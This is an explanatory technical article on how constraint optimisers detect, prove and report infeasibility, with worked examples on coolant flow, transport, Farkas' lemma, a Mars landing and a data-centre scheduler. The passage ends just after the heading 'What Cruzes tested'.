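# What a safety-constrained optimiser should do when no solution satisfies its constraints

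## What it means for a safety-constrained problem to have no solution

An optimisation problem is infeasible when no decision satisfies all of its constraints. An optimiser is a program that searches for the best decision the constraints permit, and engineers often write safety limits as constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a vessel, a minimum distance between vehicles or a cap on a dose. These limits may conflict with one another or with the job the system has to do. If they do, the equipment that relies on the optimiser still needs an output, so the designers have to decide beforehand what that output will be.

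An optimisation problem consists of a decision, an objective that ranks the possible decisions, and constraints that rule some of them out. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe give the example of an investor deciding how much money to put into each asset. The objective is to keep the overall risk low, and the constraints are a budget, limits on each holding and a minimum return. The decisions that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set. *Linear optimization*, part of the manual for the commercial solver MOSEK, illustrates this with three non-negative numbers that must add up to one, for which the feasible set is a flat triangle in space. If the investor requires a return of 12 per cent and no asset returns more than 8, the feasible set is empty and there is no least risky portfolio. Changing the objective would not help, because it only ranks the decisions that satisfy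 the constraints.

### Margins, and a pipe that is too small

A constraint margin measures how far a plan is inside a limit. It is positive if there is room to spare, zero exactly at the limit, and negative if the plan violates it. Take a machine that needs a coolant flow *x* of at least 5 litres per second, fed by a pipe whose safety rating allows at most 4. The two margins are

cooling margin = *x* − 5

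pipe margin = 4 − *x*

At a flow of 4.5 both margins are −0.5. No other flow does better on the worse of the two, and the proof takes one line: the margins add up to −1 whatever *x* is, and two numbers that add up to −1 cannot both be greater than −0.5. So −0.5 is the best achievable margin, the largest value that the worst constraint margin can take over all plans. In symbols, if m₁(*x*), m₂(*x*) and so on are the margins of plan *x*, then

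best achievable margin = max over *x* of [ min over *i* of mᵢ(*x*) ]

To find the largest margin that a plan can achieve on every limit at once, a solver can introduce an extra variable *t*, require every margin to be at least *t*, and maximise *t*. This auxiliary problem has feasible plans even when the original has none, because *t* can be as negative as necessary. A positive result means that some plan satisfies every limit with room left over, and a negative result means that the original problem is infeasible. Results very close to zero are hard to interpret in practice, because solvers work in finite precision and accept any constraint that holds to within a small tolerance.

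Modern software has little trouble detecting a contradiction this simple. *HALO-LP* (2026) includes a test problem of nearly the same form, in which one variable must be at most 0 and also at least 1. The new solver and three established ones (Clarabel, FBstab and Gurobi) correctly classified this problem, one that had an optimum, and one whose objective could improve without limit. A fifth solver, ProxQP, reached its iteration limit on the problem with the unlimited objective.

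The two margins of the pipe are comparable because both are in litres per second. Suppose the engineer had entered the pipe's rating as 240 litres per minute and left the cooling requirement in litres per second. The pipe margin would become 240 − 60*x*, and the worst margin would be least bad at a flow of about 4.02, where it would be about −0.98. Dividing each margin by its own limit gives a third answer, a flow of 4.44 that misses both limits by 11 per cent. Multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign, so the problem is infeasible whichever units are used, but the size of the shortfall and the best plan both depend on the scaling. Constraints therefore need a common scale before anyone compares their margins. Choosing one means deciding how much overload on the pipe is as bad as a given shortage of coolant, which is an engineering judgement. If nobody makes it deliberately,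 the solver's answer will depend on whichever units the constraints were entered in.

Solvers also rescale problems internally for numerical reasons, so a reader who sees a violation of 0.001 in a log file needs to know whether it was measured on the original problem or the rescaled one. By default, the solver Knitro measures violations on the problem as the user wrote it, but users can switch to the rescaled version, according to Artelys' manual page *Feasibility and infeasibility*. In Ipopt, an open-source solver, the violation that determines whether the algorithm accepts a step usually differs from the one shown on screen, according to documentation from COIN-OR, the project that distributes it.

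Suppose that coolant costs 2 per unit of flow and that a program solves the auxiliary problem for the pipe and prints "x = 4.5, cost = 9". Both numbers are correct, but the output looks exactly like the output for a problem that had a solution, and 4.5 seems like a sensible compromise. The output doesn't show that the machine will get half a litre per second less than it needs, or that the pipe will carry half a litre per second more than its rating. A person could work this out by looking up both limits and subtracting, but another program that reads *x* and sets the pump won't check the limits unless somebody has programmed it to.

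### Three situations that look alike from outside

An optimiser can fail to produce a valid plan for three reasons, which need different remedies, and an operator can't tell from the failure alone which one applies.

The most persistent kind is structural infeasibility, a lasting mismatch between the requirements and the available means. The pipe is one example, and *Parallel Optimization* (2026) gives a medical one with a much smaller gap. A planner combines several radiation treatment plans into one and requires a dose of at least 54 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) at a certain point, while other constraints limit the dose elsewhere. The first phase of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear problems, ends at a combination that delivers 53.78 gray there. Waiting will not close the gap of 0.22 gray. Lowering the requirement to 53.7 gray does, but a clinician must judge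 whether that dose is acceptable.

Structural infeasibility may also come from a plain mistake. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a widely used academic solver, lists wrong input data and wrong formulation as causes, alongside models that are infeasible by construction. To help tell these apart, the solver can extract a conflict set, a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but can if any one is removed. Xie (2026), in *ORPilot*, makes a similar distinction for a system in which a language model turns a business problem into solver code. A second attempt makes sense if the language model has written a constraint incorrectly, but Xie thinks the system should inform the user and stop if the user's own requirements contradict each other, as when all the factories together cannot meet the demand.

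At any one moment, a temporary conflict looks the same as a permanent one. Limits in a control system often depend on the system's state and the time, and *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) models them with coefficients that change with both. A set of limits can then be compatible now, incompatible in two seconds and compatible again in four. In the pipe example, the rating might be 4 only because a second pipe is closed for maintenance. If the two pipes together can carry 6, the feasible set will run from 5 to 6 as soon as the second one reopens, and the best achievable margin will rise from −0.5 to +0.5. Redesigning the plant would be an overreaction, though the machine may still overheat before then.

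In the remaining case, a valid plan exists but the solver fails to find it. Suppose the flow depends on a pump setting. It peaks at 4.5 around setting 2, falls, and then rises to a higher peak of 6 around setting 8. The machine still needs 5, and this time the pipe is wide enough. A solver that starts from setting 1 and improves its plan in small steps will stop at setting 2 with a margin of −0.5, because every small change from there makes things worse. This is the same margin as in the pipe example, but here setting 8 would have given +1. Artelys warns that even when the user's model is feasible, a local solver can settle at a point where every small move increases the violation if the problem is non-convex, which loosely means that it has more than one peak. It advises running the solver again from other starting points. Only a global solver can show that no valid plan exists, and Boyd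 and Vandenberghe note that the worst-case effort of global methods grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

The pump example shows why a negative margin in a returned plan does not prove infeasibility. Any plan gives a lower bound on the best achievable margin. If some plan reaches −0.5, the best margin is at least −0.5 and could be positive. Proving infeasibility takes an upper bound below zero that holds for every plan, including those the solver never tried. For the pipe, adding the two margins gave such a bound. For linear problems in general, solvers can produce this proof as a certificate of infeasibility, a short piece of data that anyone can use to check that no solution exists. Feasibility is easier to prove, since a single plan with no negative margin is enough.

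A solver that runs out of time has not proved that a problem has no solution. *Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025) tests the solver torchPDLP on 29 standard problems known to have no solution, and counts a detection only when there is a certificate. The solver detected 22 of them within 100,000 iterations. The other seven also have no solution, but a user could not have learned that from those runs. A rarer and more worrying error is to report an optimal solution where none exists, which happened on one instance from the same collection in the experiments of *H-PDLP* (2026).

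Good solver software reports these outcomes with different messages. SAS's *Solver Termination Messages* lists one for a problem that "might be infeasible", used when the solver could not identify a feasible point, another for a problem the solver has detected to be infeasible, and a third for reaching the time limit. Ipopt has separate codes for running out of iterations, wall-clock time and processor time. When it gets stuck at a point that minimises the violation nearby, COIN-OR's wording is cautious: "Problem may be infeasible." Entering the pipe's two limits as a lower and an upper bound on the flow would produce a different message, which reports inconsistent bounds and advises that the model likely contains an error. A program that calls the solver and reads only the numbers will miss these distinctions.

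### What the system does, and what it reports

Designers have several responses available, and the pipe shows how they differ.

The optimiser can stop and return no plan. For a production schedule that nobody has started to carry out, this does little harm beyond delay. In a running plant, returning no plan still leaves the pump in some state. It may hold its last setting or halt. If it halts, flow is zero and the cooling margin is −5, a shortfall ten times as large as at the compromise.

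The optimiser can instead return a least-violation answer, the plan that breaks the constraints by as little as possible. Designers usually obtain one by adding slack variables, which measure how far the plan violates each softened limit, and penalising them in the objective by a factor called the penalty weight. Which plan counts as least-violating depends on how violation is measured, and even the pipe example has three plausible measures.

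| Flow | Cooling margin | Pipe margin | Largest violation | Total violation | Limits violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three, 4.5 is the best if judged by the largest violation and the worst if judged by the number of violated limits. Total violation is the same for all three. Rousseas and colleagues object to slack variables because they mix up how many constraints hold with how badly the others fail, and can lead a controller to violate many limits slightly when it could have kept most of them intact. Their own algorithms choose which soft constraints (those that may be violated) to drop, and enforce the rest in full. The largest set of constraints that can hold together is difficult to compute, so in practice controllers approximate it. The algorithms also assume that the hard constraints,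 which may never be violated, are always compatible with each other. If both of the pipe's limits are hard, that assumption fails and the algorithms have no constraint they can drop.

A backup action is one that the designers prepared and checked in advance for when the optimiser has no valid plan. Here it might be to cut the machine's load until a flow of 3 is enough, which makes every flow from 3 to 4 acceptable. The optimiser could not have found this action because it could only choose the flow. A backup's reliability depends on how well it was checked, and it may not suit conditions that the designers did not foresee.

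The system can also ask a person which limit to relax. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes tools that explain a conflict in ordinary language and adjust the model according to the user's reply. It also argues that most existing methods look for the smallest adjustment that restores feasibility and tend to overlook what the user wanted. The smallest change may well be one the user would refuse. However, a controller that must act many times a second cannot wait for a reply.

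Silent fallback means returning a substitute answer, or changing a constraint, without telling the user that the original requirement was not met. It can happen without any intent to deceive. When the solver in Xie's system finds a model infeasible, the software sends the error back to the language model and asks it to revise the code, up to a set number of times. Xie argues that if the requirements contradict each other, no reformulation can succeed and the loop wastes time before failing. This holds only if every reformulation keeps all the requirements. A revision that loosens the contested limit would succeed, and Xie says the pipeline has no step that checks a solution once the solver reports it as optimal. It is unclear how often this happens, and the large supply-chain test doesn't show it, because Xie set the capacities so that a solution would exist.

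Unlike the other responses, silent fallback is defined by what the system reports. A system can use a least-violation answer or a backup action with or without declaring it. Ipopt, for example, returns its point of smallest violation with a status code. If a script discards the code and forwards only the point, the pump still runs at 4.5, but the violation is hidden. What a system does when it has no valid plan and what it reports are therefore separate questions. A plant could switch to an excellent backup every night without anyone learning that its cooling is too small, or it could send accurate warnings while its pump stands still.

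A useful report for the pipe would identify both limits, give each margin in its own units, and state whether the solver has proved that no flow works or has only failed to find one. It also has to reach somebody who can change the pipe or the machine, and that person may never see a line in a log file. Operators would soon learn to ignore an alarm that reported every one-second conflict, so some systems add a persistence rule, which sets how long a margin must stay negative, or how far below zero it must fall, before the system alerts a person.

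## A linear solver that proves a transport plan impossible

When a linear problem has no solution, a solver can prove it, and the proof also shows which constraints conflict. *Debugging infeasibility*, a chapter in the manual for the MOSEK solver, gives the example of a company that ships goods from three plants to four stores. Each plant has a maximum output, each store must receive exactly what it ordered, and only seven of the twelve possible routes are open. The table gives the cost per unit on each open route.

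| | Store 1 | Store 2 | Store 3 | Store 4 | Maximum output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | 200 |
| Plant 2 | – | – | 5 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Plant 3 | 1 | – | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Order | 1,100 | 200 | 500 | 500 | |

The orders total 2,300 units and the plants can supply only 2,200, so the problem is infeasible. A person can see this at a glance here, but would struggle to in a model with thousands of constraints.

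### What the solver returns

MOSEK returns the status "primal infeasible" for this problem, where "primal" refers to the problem as the user wrote it. Every linear problem also has a dual problem, with one variable for each constraint of the original. When an optimum exists, the values of these variables give the change in the lowest cost if a constraint's limit moves slightly. An infeasible problem has no lowest cost, so MOSEK stores a certificate of infeasibility in their place, which is a set of weights on the constraints.

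The user can also switch on a short infeasibility report that lists every constraint with a non-zero weight. For the transport problem, it lists the limits of plants 1 and 3, the orders of stores 1 and 2, and the rule that shipments from plant 3 to stores 3 and 4 cannot be negative, all with a weight of 1.

Checking this proof takes only addition and subtraction. Plants 1 and 3 together ship at most 1,200 units. Stores 1 and 2 must receive 1,300, and no other plant can reach them. Plant 3 would therefore have to send −100 units or less to stores 3 and 4, which is impossible. The check is worth doing because the manual's explanation names plant 2's limit where the solver's report lists plant 3's. The weights produce no contradiction when plant 2's limit replaces plant 3's, so the report has the right pair.

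The certificate also locates the shortage more precisely than the totals do. It omits plant 2 because that plant serves only stores 3 and 4 and can already fill both orders. If the company expanded plant 2 to 1,100 units, total supply would equal total demand, but the same certificate would still prove the plan impossible. The manual sensibly suggests comparing supply with demand as an early check. Passing that check is necessary for feasibility but does not guarantee it.

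### Farkas' lemma

Such weights exist for every infeasible linear problem. This is Farkas' lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas. Write every constraint with "less than or equal to", so that the system becomes A*x* ≤ *b*, where A holds the coefficients and *b* the limits. The lemma then states:

A*x* ≤ *b* has no solution if and only if there are weights *y* ≥ 0 with Aᵀ*y* = 0 and *b*ᵀ*y* < 0.

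In words, multiply each constraint by its weight and add the results. The left-hand sides cancel completely, the right-hand sides add up to a negative number, and the sum claims that zero is less than or equal to that negative number. Take four constraints on two quantities:

1. x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10
2. x₁ ≤ 4
3. x₂ ≤ 5
4. x₁ ≥ 1

Adding the second and third constraints gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 9, which contradicts the first. In the form the lemma uses, the first constraint is −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −10, and adding the constraints with weights 1, 1, 1 and 0 gives 0 ≤ −1.

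One half of the lemma is easy to prove. A plan that satisfied all the constraints would also satisfy any sum of them with non-negative weights, so if one such sum is 0 ≤ −1, no plan can satisfy them all. Andersen's *How to use Farkas' lemma to say something important about linear infeasible problems* (2011) gives this argument for constraints written as equations in non-negative variables.

The other half, that suitable weights always exist, is less obvious. MOSEK's *elementary intro to infeasibility* (2018) explains it for equations. Elimination repeatedly adds multiples of one equation to another until it reaches either a solution or a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If it reaches a contradiction, the multipliers used are the certificate. In the article's example, which has four equations and five unknowns, the weights −1, −2, 0 and 1 produce 0 = 0.5.

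Elimination also works for inequalities, as long as no step multiplies one by a negative number. In the small example, x₁ must be at least 10 − x₂, at least 1 and at most 4. A suitable x₁ exists only if neither lower bound exceeds 4, which requires x₂ ≥ 6. The third constraint says x₂ ≤ 5, so elimination ends in the contradiction 6 ≤ 5. Tracing the steps back gives the weights 1, 1, 1 and 0 again.

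The weights also give an upper bound that proves the best achievable margin is negative. The margins of the first three constraints are x₁ + x₂ − 10, 4 − x₁ and 5 − x₂, which add up to −1 for every plan, so at least one must be −1/3 or lower. A plan with x₁ = 4⅓ and x₂ = 5⅓ reaches −1/3 on all three, so −1/3 is the best achievable margin.

A certificate does not depend on the algorithm that found it, so Andersen thinks users should expect one, and ask to see it, whenever software declares a linear problem infeasible. The certificate also gives a quick test of a proposed repair. Raising the limit on x₁ from 4 to 4.5 changes the sum of the right-hand sides from −1 to −0.5. That is still negative, so the old weights still prove infeasibility and the solver need not run again. But a repair can invalidate the certificate and still leave the problem infeasible for another reason, as MOSEK's manual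 warns.

The weights contain rounding errors, so MOSEK's *Retrieving infeasibility certificates* uses a threshold, 10⁻⁷ in its sample code, to decide which weights matter. Numerical errors can also make the solver wrongly report a badly scaled or barely feasible problem as infeasible, and a poor-quality certificate may be a sign of this.

In safety verification, infeasibility can be the desired answer. An engineer can write "the vehicle starts here, obeys these dynamics and enters the forbidden region" as constraints, and an infeasibility certificate proves that no such trajectory exists in the model. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (Robbins, Siefert and Pangborn, 2025) uses such a certificate to verify the safety of trajectories in one of its numerical examples.

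### Which constraints are in conflict

In the small example the fourth constraint has weight zero, so removing it leaves the contradiction intact. The other three are all necessary for the contradiction. Without the first, the plan (4, 5) works. Without the second, (5, 5) works, and without the third, (4, 6) does. The first three constraints are therefore a conflict set.

The constraints with non-zero weights always contain a conflict set, but they may contain more than one. Suppose we add a fifth constraint, x₂ ≤ 3. Constraints 1, 2 and 5 now form a second conflict set. The weights 2, 2, 1, 0 and 1 are a valid certificate, since the weighted constraints add up to 0 ≤ −4, but the constraints with non-zero weights include both conflict sets. A user who wants an irreducible set has to remove constraints from this list.

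The simplest way to find a minimal set of conflicting constraints is to delete them one at a time and solve the problem again after each deletion. If the problem is still infeasible, the deleted constraint was unnecessary and stays out; otherwise it goes back in. With the original four constraints, each of the first three deletions makes the problem feasible, so those constraints go back in, and the fourth stays out. This takes one solve per constraint, which is slow for a large model, so it helps to start with only the constraints that have non-zero weights. Every solve also has to finish, because a time-out doesn't show whether that constraint is needed.

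With five constraints, the result depends on the order in which the procedure tests them. Going from first to last, it discards the third constraint, because x₂ ≤ 3 keeps the problem infeasible without it, and ends with constraints 1, 2 and 5. In the opposite order, it discards the fifth and ends with 1, 2 and 3. Both answers are correct, but a user who sees only the second answer might raise the limit in constraint 3 from 5 to 6 and find the problem still infeasible. A repair has to break every conflict set, and here relaxing constraint 1 or 2 far enough would break both.

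Some solvers can find a conflict set on request. *Solutions*, a page in the manual for the Julia modelling library JuMP, shows the command for this. The user then checks whether the solver found a conflict set and can copy its constraints into a small separate model for inspection.

A conflict set narrows the search for a repair but doesn't determine which constraint to relax. MOSEK's manual makes the transport problem feasible by removing store 2's order. Removing store 1's order, plant 1's limit or plant 3's limit would have worked just as well mathematically. If plant 3's limit is the safe capacity of a boiler and store 2's order is a sales target, most people would remove the order, but the coefficients don't distinguish a safety limit from a sales target. Somebody has to supply that information, either by setting priorities in advance or by deciding when the conflict arises, for example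 after a scheduler sends the conflict set to its operator.

The user may also want to know how far a chosen constraint has to move. To find out, the manual suggests an elastic model, which adds a slack variable to the constraint with a penalty weight of 1. That weight is too low for the transport problem. If the user softens store 2's order, the cheapest plan leaves all 200 units undelivered, although a shortfall of 100 would be enough. Each unit delivered to store 2 costs 2 in transport and takes up capacity that could save 3 elsewhere, so the shortfall drops to 100 only when the penalty weight exceeds 5. The manual separately advises removing the objective function while debugging, which avoids this problem because the solver then minimises only the slack.

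### The homogeneous embedding and a landing on Mars

Many solvers use interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through points that strictly satisfy every inequality. The standard versions assume that such points exist. *Customized Interior-Point Methods Solver for Embedded Real-Time Convex Optimization* (Jang and Lee, 2025) names two solvers for embedded computers, CVXGEN and QOCO, that rely on this assumption and fail to converge on infeasible problems. On such a problem, a landing computer running either solver would get neither a plan nor a proof that none exists.

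The homogeneous embedding avoids this by replacing the original problem with a slightly larger one that always has a solution. It adds two non-negative variables, tau (τ) and kappa (κ). Tau multiplies every limit, so the small example becomes

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10τ, x₁ ≤ 4τ, x₂ ≤ 5τ, x₁ ≥ τ

Setting every variable to zero satisfies all of these, so the new problem is feasible. But adding the second and third inequalities and combining the result with the first gives 10τ ≤ 9τ, so τ must be zero. If the first limit were 8 instead of 10, τ could be positive, and dividing x₁ and x₂ by τ would give a plan for the original problem.

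The embedded problem also contains the constraint weights from Farkas' lemma, and kappa measures the size of the contradiction they produce. In the small example, which has no objective, κ equals minus the weighted sum of the limits, so the weights 1, 1, 1 and 0 give κ = 1. The solver starts with both variables at 1 and keeps them positive while it drives their product towards zero, which steers it away from the useless solution where everything is zero. At the end there are two informative outcomes:

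- If τ is positive, dividing the solution by τ gives the optimum of the original problem.
- If τ is zero and κ is positive, the solver has a certificate. Either the weights prove that no plan exists, or the certificate shows that the dual problem is infeasible, in which case any feasible plan could be improved without limit. The solver tells these apart by looking at the limits and the objective separately.

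Jang and Lee built a solver of this kind for guidance computers. It handles quadratic costs and second-order cone constraints, which include limits on the length of a vector, such as total thrust. They tested it on a 650-megahertz ARM processor with a simulated Mars landing. The lander starts 800 metres up and 200 metres to the side, descending at 75 metres per second. It must come to rest at the landing point after a fixed flight time, within limits on thrust, tilt and fuel. The landing is feasible in 48 seconds but not in 25, which Jang and Lee confirmed with an established solver, ECOS. For each flight time, they made ten problems by varying the number of time points in the trajectory from 25 to 500.

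On all ten infeasible problems the solver reached a certificate in 7 or 8 iterations. Tau had fallen below one millionth by then, and kappa was between 0.16 and 0.18. Since τ never reaches exactly zero on a computer, the solver tests whether the weighted constraints cancel to within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and whether the weighted limits have the right sign. (The printed formula for the sign test contradicts the definition given earlier in the paper, which looks like a misprint. One row of the results also repeats tau and kappa from another row, and they don't match the ratio printed beside them.)

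The small and steady number of iterations is encouraging for a computer that must finish by a deadline, but all ten problems describe the same impossible flight at different levels of detail. Jang and Lee did not test flight times just below the shortest possible one, where the contradiction would be slight and rounding errors would matter more. They report running times for the feasible landings but only iteration counts for the infeasible ones. ECOS also uses a form of homogeneous embedding, so its confirmation is not entirely independent.

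The certificate rules out a landing in 25 seconds, but the same lander can land safely in 48. A guidance program that receives such a certificate should try other flight times before giving up on the landing site. Jang and Lee suggest that the information could trigger contingency strategies, but they did not build or test one.

### Where proof stops

Even for a linear problem, a solver can prove infeasibility without keeping a certificate. Most solvers simplify a problem before running the main algorithm, a step called presolve, and may find a contradiction there. If some variables must be whole numbers, a certificate of this kind may not exist. For example, if *x* must be a whole number between 0.4 and 0.6, no plan exists, but the problem is feasible without the whole-number requirement, so no weights can produce a contradiction. The solver has to rule out the possibilities case by case,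 and MOSEK provides certificates only for problems with continuous variables.

On a non-convex problem a local solver can get stuck even though a plan exists, as in the pump example, so its failure doesn't prove that the problem is impossible. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* therefore uses the phrase "appears to be locally infeasible". AIMMS's *Troubleshooting*, part of the documentation for another modelling system, shows how a poor starting point can cause problems for the solver CONOPT. One of its examples is the constraint XY + UV ≤ 100 with all four variables starting at zero. The starting point satisfies the constraint, but every first derivative is zero there, and CONOPT may report an error in that constraint. Starting one variable at 10 can be enough to prevent the error. Knitro users can automate the restarts that Artelys recommends.

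A solver that times out has shown whether a feasible plan exists only if it has already found one. Learning systems can estimate their constraints only from samples, so they can at best declare infeasibility with a stated level of confidence.

A calling program therefore needs both the reason the solver stopped and a description of what, if anything, it returned. Pyomo, a modelling library for Python, and JuMP both keep these in separate fields. JuMP's *Solutions* page, written for its solver interface, lists the combinations that can occur. The last column of this table adds the conclusion each combination supports.

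| What happened | Reason for stopping | What the solver returns | What the program may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex solver proved infeasibility | INFEASIBLE | A certificate | No plan exists, and anyone can check the proof |
| Integer search proved infeasibility | INFEASIBLE | Nothing | No plan exists, if the solver is correct |
| Presolve found a fault but not its kind | INFEASIBLE_OR_UNBOUNDED | Nothing | Remove the objective and solve again |
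| Local search got stuck | LOCALLY_INFEASIBLE | A violating point, or nothing | A plan may exist elsewhere |
| Time ran out without a plan | TIME_LIMIT | Nothing | Feasibility is unknown |
| Time ran out with a plan | TIME_LIMIT | A feasible point | The problem is feasible, but a better plan may exist |

A single status code could not convey all this. For instance, the solver CPLEX has a status for integer problems that combines "optimal" with "infeasible". It means that CPLEX found the optimum of its simplified problem but could not turn it into a feasible plan for the original. According to JuMP's documentation, the interface was designed partly to handle this status.

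A program should check why the solver stopped as well as whether an error occurred. MOSEK's *Accessing the solution* distinguishes a response code, for unexpected errors such as running out of memory, from a termination code, for ordinary events such as reaching a time limit. A program that requests both codes but reads only the response code could treat a time-out as a success.

### Reading the variables without the status

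A test in the source code of PuLP, a widely used Python library for linear models, shows how convincing the output of an infeasible problem can be. The model minimises cost over four variables. One of its constraints requires the sum of an empty list to be at least 5, which amounts to 0 ≥ 5. The expected result is the status "infeasible" together with the values x = 4, y = −1, z = 6 and w = 0. These values satisfy every other constraint and give a cost of 54.

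A real program could easily produce such a constraint. Suppose a buyer requires at least five units from approved suppliers, but a data error has left the list of approved suppliers empty. A script that reads the four values without checking the status would receive an order that looks sensible, even though the approval rule had no effect on it. The script would have caused this silent fallback, since PuLP did report the status.

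JuMP users have argued about whether the library should prevent this. In *JuMP: Behaviour of value for infeasible models*, a thread on the Julia forum, a user named Samuel described a model that required *x* to be between −1 and 1 and also at least 2. With the solver GLPK, the status was correctly "infeasible", but asking for the value of *x* returned a number. With Gurobi, the same request raised an error until he switched off presolve. Gurobi then produced a certificate, which JuMP counted as a result, so the request returned a number again. A developer who had tested only Gurobi's default settings might believe that JuMP always blocks such requests.

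A maintainer replied that the design was intentional. He argued that if JuMP raised an error only when no solution existed, users would assume that any value returned without an error was good. But solvers can also return infeasible points, nearly feasible points and certificates, so a program has to check the status anyway. Samuel objected that many people would forget, and another participant admitted to not always checking. The maintainer conceded that JuMP's own tutorials mostly didn't follow the recommendation. Both sides have a point, but forgetting is the more likely mistake, and it does more harm when the numbers go straight to a machine. The discussion led to a new function, is_solved_and_feasible, which combines the necessary checks, and the current manual recommends calling it before reading any values.

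A program that ignores the solver's status cannot count on the returned numbers to reveal that the problem is infeasible. Andersen explains that looking at the returned plan made some sense with the older two-phase simplex method, whose first phase tries to reduce the violation. With the dual simplex and interior-point methods that are now common, the plan returned for an infeasible problem is "somewhat arbitrary" and perhaps not much better than all zeros. The dual values can also mislead, because the solver returns the certificate in the place where it normally returns prices. In the transport problem, the program could read the weight on plant 1's limit as a saving of 1 for each extra unit of capacity.

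A program can also test the returned values against the original constraints. JuMP has a function that lists every violated constraint and the size of each violation, and an empty list means the plan is feasible. A similar check on the PuLP model would have to include the constraint that has no variables, which every plan violates by 5.

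## A data-centre scheduler that reports the conflict to its operator

A data-centre scheduler, which decides where computing jobs run, faces a problem much like the transport company's, with power supplies and water permits in place of plant outputs. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes such a scheduler for AI workloads. If no placement satisfies every limit, the scheduler reports the conflict set to its operator instead of returning a placement that breaks a limit.

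### The limits on a placement

The scheduler solves a new problem every five to fifteen minutes, using fresh measurements from the sites and the network between them. It chooses one site for each workload and a route for its traffic to minimise a weighted sum of carbon emissions and water use. A site cannot host any workloads while the carbon intensity of its local grid, in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, is above the site's ceiling. The workloads at a site must together stay within its water permit and power supply. Each workload has a maximum latency, the longest time its signals may take to travel through the network, and the traffic on each optical link must fit the link's capacity. A simulation of the infrastructure (a "digital twin") later checks the solver's placement against legal rules on where data may go.

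Suppose that nine jobs need 100 kilowatts each, and that there are three sites:

- Site A has plenty of power, but its cooling uses 2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour and its permit allows 600 litres an hour. It can host three jobs.
- Site B also has plenty of power, but its grid currently emits 420 grams per kilowatt-hour against a ceiling of 400. It can host none.
- Site C has clean power and enough water, but a supply of only 500 kilowatts. It can host five.

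There is room for only eight of the nine jobs, so the problem is infeasible. The conflict set contains A's water permit, B's carbon ceiling, C's power limit and the requirement that all nine jobs run. Dropping any one of the four would make a valid placement possible.

Cruzes writes that the solver returns this set, but for an integer problem like this one, the scheduler would often have to compute it separately. The scheduler also removes every site that is over its carbon ceiling before it calls the solver, to make the problem smaller. A conflict set computed from the smaller problem would include A's water permit and C's power limit but not B's carbon ceiling, because site B is no longer in it. The operator might then order a larger power supply for C even though B's grid will be clean enough by the next morning. The scheduler therefore has to record why it removed each site and add those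 limits to the report.

### Why Cruzes rejects a best-effort placement

Many carbon-aware schedulers put emissions in the objective, so the optimiser can trade higher emissions for lower cost or better performance. Cruzes considers this suitable for a preference but not for a legal maximum. In the example, a scheduler with penalties might put a fourth job at site A, use 800 litres an hour when the permit allows 600, and return what looks like a complete schedule. Whether it does so depends on the penalty weight, which neither physics nor regulation determines. If the weight is too low, the scheduler will routinely break the permit.

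Cruzes accepts that penalties may be preferable when a limit is only an operational target, or when the hard limits leave no solution and the operator needs one anyway. His claim that a penalty-based scheduler would violate the limits silently doesn't follow from the use of penalties. A model with slack variables computes the excess of 200 litres an hour, and the program could display it beside the placement. The argument about penalty weights is stronger, because reporting the excess clearly would not make it legal.

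Returning no new placement also leaves open what happens to jobs that are already running. Suppose a training run started at site B when the grid was at 390 grams, and the grid has since risen to 420. Cruzes describes training runs as effectively immobile once placed, so the scheduler must either exceed the ceiling or interrupt the run. If the digital twin keeps rejecting placements until the cycle's time runs out, the scheduler keeps the current placement and alerts the operator. For a proven conflict, Cruzes suggests postponing batch jobs or letting the operator choose which limit to relax and by how much, but he doesn't say what the scheduler should do by default until the operator answers. If it keeps the current placement here too, the company may break the carbon rule anyway, and the operator needs to know that.

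### Conflicts that pass and conflicts that call for investment

Cruzes classifies infeasibility as transient or structural according to how long it lasts. A grid's carbon intensity can change by a factor of two or more within a day, so a site that is over its ceiling in the evening may be usable again overnight. Batch jobs can wait for that, and the scheduler can move portable jobs with close deadlines before a forecast conflict begins. If the feasible set stays empty or nearly empty throughout the planning period, better scheduling won't help. The company has to run fewer workloads, get a limit changed, or invest, though buying more processors won't help if the shortage is in water or clean power.

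The limits in the conflict set suggest where the money could go.

| Limit in the conflict set | Investment that could ease it |
|---|---|
| Carbon ceiling | Contracts for renewable power, or generation on site |
| Water permit | Cooling that uses less water, or water recycling |
| Power supply | A larger grid connection, on-site generation or batteries |
| Latency | Compliant sites closer to the users |
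| Network capacity | More bandwidth on the optical links |

The conflict set identifies the candidates for change, not, as Cruzes says, the smallest change that would restore feasibility. The scheduler has to calculate the size of each change separately. In the example, the ninth job would fit if A's permit rose by 200 litres an hour, if C had another 100 kilowatts, or if the carbon intensity at B fell by 20 grams. These options have very different costs, and some help only if made in full. For example, lowering B's carbon intensity from 420 to 405 grams would achieve nothing, but lowering it to 400 would make the whole site available.

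Seasonal water shortages last for weeks and return every summer, so they do not fit neatly into either category. Cruzes recommends planning for them months ahead, for example by reserving capacity at other sites.

It is worth checking the model for mistakes before anyone invests. When a workload moves, one constraint in the paper requires the network delay plus the time to copy the workload's data to stay within the latency limit. This is probably a mistake, because the data is copied only once and the latency limit applies to every request. Copying 100 gigabytes over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 8 seconds, which is 160 times a latency limit of 50 milliseconds. Cruzes notes that a language model's files can total hundreds of gigabytes, so the constraint would forbid almost every move of a latency-sensitive model. If a conflict set included this constraint, a company could decide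 to build sites near its users when the fault was in a formula. Elsewhere the paper says that the model ignores the cost of moving workloads, so it is unclear whether the tested version included the constraint.

### What Cruzes tested

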